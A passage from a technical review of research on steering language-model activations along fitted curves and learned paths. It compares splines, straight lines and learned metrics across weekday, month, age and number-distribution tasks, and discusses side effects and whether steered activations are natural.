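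Weekday questions for Llama 3.1 70B were grouped by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The activations for each group formed a circle, and the circles lined up into a bent cylinder. The model was less certain when the numbers were larger, so position along the cylinder reflected its confidence. Steering around the circle for any of the first three groups kept the days in order.

They also trained a small video model to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. They fitted a spline to the 64-dimensional activations of its image encoder, with the car's position as the coordinate. The decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when they moved the activations along the spline, but with a straight line the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

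These frames are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between the two curves. Wurgaft and colleagues computed the video model's "output" probabilities from the distances between its activations and points on the activation curve, so a high correlation was nearly guaranteed.

### What the labels and the order build in

The spline passes exactly through every centroid, so when steering from Monday to Thursday reaches Tuesday's position, the edit inserts the average activation of questions whose answer is Tuesday. The model should then lean towards Tuesday. The orderly sequence of answers therefore comes largely from the order in which the curve visits the centroids. The researchers chose that order themselves for letters and ages, and took it from the angles for weekdays and months, where they also chose to close the loop.

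The experiment can test the behaviour between centroids. There is little room between them for the 91 ages and more for the seven weekdays. Comparing the smooth curve with straight segments joining the same centroids would show whether the curve adds anything beyond visiting the right points in the right order.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose concepts with a known structure that appears directly in the answers. Refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking have no obvious order, so there is no list of intermediate values to average. The researchers also looked only at the next token, not longer passages of text.

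### Replacing labels with output distances

Oozeer and colleagues tried to remove the need for labels and a chosen order. They steered with an encoder that had learned Hellinger distances between the model's outputs (described in the section on autoencoders), so the researcher supplies only the list of possible answers.

To steer, they look for the shortest path between two activations under the encoder's pullback metric. They place 50 points on the straight line between two centroids, fix the ends, and adjust the points in between to reduce

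L = Σₖ √(‖J(aₖ)Δₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖²)

Here Δₖ is the step from point aₖ to the next point, J is the encoder's matrix of derivatives, and ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.001, a step of length 1 that doesn't change the encoder's output counts as 0.03. Each point on the path replaces the model's whole activation. Training the encoder doesn't require labels, but computing the centroids at the two ends of the path does.

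They compared this with the straight line and the labelled spline, both within the 64 PCA coordinates. Their energies appear to be averages over the path instead of sums, so they aren't on the same scale as those above.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Final target probability, straight line or spline | Final target probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
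| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

In every task, the learned path ended with more probability on the target than the better baseline did. Oozeer and colleagues report 1.4 to 5.7 times as much, although their own values for letters give a ratio of about 1.2. The path was 12 times as natural as the better baseline for weekdays and 2.4 times as natural for months, but it was less natural for letters and much less natural for ages.

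#### The end of the path

The learned distance cannot explain any of the improvement in the final probability, because all three paths end at the same target centroid. This is why the straight line and the spline have identical final probabilities. The learned path's final probability differs only because that path inserts all 4,096 numbers of the centroid, while the other two insert 64 coordinates and keep the rest of the prompt's activation. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and attribute part of the advantage to this difference.

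The same difference makes the energies harder to interpret. In the weekday task, a weekday was the model's most likely next token at only 4–5% of the points on the two baseline paths, compared with 100% on the learned path. The baselines scored badly largely because the model rarely answered with a day. Oozeer and colleagues leave the obvious control, a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, to later work.

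Their other results suggest that the control would do well. They trained 22 encoders on the 64 PCA coordinates, with various distances and settings, and every one steered almost exactly like a straight line. They also computed the exact metric for weekdays by differentiating through the rest of the language model, which took about three minutes per pair instead of 30 seconds. The paths differed from the learned ones by only 0.2% of the distance between the ends. They take this as proof that the encoder is a faithful substitute for the exact metric. But both searches start from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither search moved far from it. Measuring how far each path bends would show whether that happened.

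#### The spline's advantage disappears

These baselines include the comparison missing earlier, between a straight line and a spline in the same 64 coordinates. The two have almost equal energies, with the spline slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages.

This doesn't refute Wurgaft and colleagues, because their edits to the 64 coordinates moved the model from day to day, while such edits mostly didn't in the rerun. The two groups also used different phrasings, and Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model. Still, the fitted curve did not have lower energy in the one test with matched edits.

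#### Why more answers make it harder

Oozeer and colleagues suspect that their encoder becomes less accurate as the number of answers grows, or that it needed more training. The distance itself may also contribute to the problem. In small Hellinger steps, the shortest route from the output "certainly Monday" to "certainly Thursday" is a gradual blend of the two, with length 1.11. Passing through "certainly Tuesday" and "certainly Wednesday" takes three such blends, with a total length of 3.33. The jumps that count as unnatural are therefore shorter under a distance based on outputs, if the activations allow them. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by measuring along the fitted output curve, which excludes the blends.

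The answers along the paths fit this explanation. The learned path passed through 63% of the expected in-between answers for weekdays, 50% for months, 28% for letters and 14% for ages. The spline passed through 95% of the ages, as expected from its construction. But a pure blend of two non-overlapping outputs would have an average energy of about 0.11, so blending alone can't explain the 0.531 for ages.

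### Curves of number distributions

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a concept that varies continuously, unlike the seven weekdays. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation varied.

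They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards one of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the output distribution had a mean near 500 but was much too wide. Along a spline through the average activations, its standard deviation stayed near 100. They plot these results but don't report scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with the other studies.

It is tempting to think that a straight line must widen the output, because it blends two distributions. An equal blend of the two ends would indeed have a standard deviation of 224. But a language model's final step turns activations into logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant, and averaging the logarithms of two normal distributions with the same width gives

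−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) + constant

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation exactly 100. If the model's outputs were perfectly normal and the final step were linear, the straight line would have worked. The widening must come from departures from these conditions, perhaps in the probabilities of unlikely numbers or in the normalisation before the logits. The curve is therefore needed because of how this model represents the concept, rather than because of the concept itself.

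Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise the mean from an activation. A classifier trained to separate means of 300 and 350 did worse the further along the curve they applied it, which suggests that no single direction represents "a higher mean" along the whole curve. Steering with a smoothly changing combination of the classifiers' directions kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means from about 300 to 500.

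### Does staying near the curve make an edit natural?

Another experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* complicates the idea of a natural path. Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through. The mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. So even without steering, the model leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100 as it moves from one belief to the other. Wide outputs are natural when the evidence has just changed. A fitted curve therefore contains only some of the model's natural states, and steering along it means choosing those over others.

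#### How quality falls with steering strength

The usual argument for staying near the curve is that later layers handle familiar activations better. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this into a formula. For each prompt, they take two prepared answers, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of the sum of those probabilities, so it measures how likely the model is to give one of the two answers, regardless of which.

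On Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose in proportion to the steering strength m at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain the fall by a loss of validity as the activation leaves the manifold:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation comes closest to the manifold, and L and p set how fast validity falls at higher strengths. With m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.1 at m = 6. Utility is βD(m) + b. The fitted curves had an R² above 0.95 in most settings.

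The close fit is weak evidence about manifolds, because Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to one. They fitted m₊, L and p to the utility scores, with separate values for negative strengths. With β and b, that makes eight adjustable parameters, enough to fit almost any smooth, single-peaked curve. The same curve would appear if damage simply grew with the size of the edit. Utility can also fall when the model switches to a third answer that is just as good.

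All their interventions were linear, either adding vectors or making small changes to the network's weights. The account predicts that a nonlinear edit which follows the manifold should keep utility high at strengths where a straight edit loses it, but they did not test this. A test would compare curved and straight edits with the same preference.

They also showed that the performance of a straight-line baseline can depend heavily on its direction. On Gemma, adding a vector trained to raise preference while preserving utility scored 1.65 out of 2 on AxBench's combined measure, compared with 1.06 for the difference of the class means. Raval and colleagues did not test Curveball against a trained straight direction, so their baselines may have been weak.

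#### Activations that no prompt produces

In a stricter sense, an activation is "natural" only if some prompt would produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a steering vector almost never produces such an activation. A model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. For networks with smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero. They show that it isn't zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero.

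The result holds for random vectors and for differences of class means. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered activation equal another prompt's activation, but the two activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

These theorems don't cover nonlinear edits, but the counting argument behind them applies more widely. A spline contains infinitely many points, and only a finite number of them could be natural activations, meaning ones that a prompt can produce. Even the centroids are averages, which may not match the activation from any prompt. Following the curve therefore doesn't ensure that an edited activation is natural in this sense.

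The standard is also too strict to tell good edits from bad ones. An activation that differs from a natural one by a billionth counts as unreachable, although the model would behave almost identically with either. The experiments are more informative about distance. On three language models, Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts whose activations matched the steered ones, but the closest they found were still far away and didn't reproduce the steered behaviour. Repeating that search for activations steered along a spline would show whether prompts can get closer to them. For safety testing, Mishra and colleagues conclude that making a model misbehave by steering it doesn't show that a prompt could do the same.

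#### Side effects in practice

Most users care whether the model still works after the edit. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which covers nonlinear methods besides FLAS, no activation steering method had a better overall balance than prompting. Spherical Steering, for example, rotates an activation towards a target direction and keeps its length fixed, so the edit follows a sphere instead of a straight line. ODESteer takes several small steps and recomputes the direction each time. Both followed the general pattern, in which side effects grew with the strength of the concept.

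Learned interventions, whether or not they were linear, generally balanced concept ratings and side effects better than those computed directly from activations. On Gemma-2-9B-it, A-PSR, which learns a direction and a separate strength for each token, raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, while the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

Sphere-following and step-by-step edits are simpler than a surface fitted to a model's activations, so these results don't show how well fitted curves would work. Manifold steering couldn't be included in the comparison as it stands, because the training data are pairs of responses, one that expresses a concept and one that doesn't. This gives only two centroids per concept, and a natural spline through two points is a straight line.
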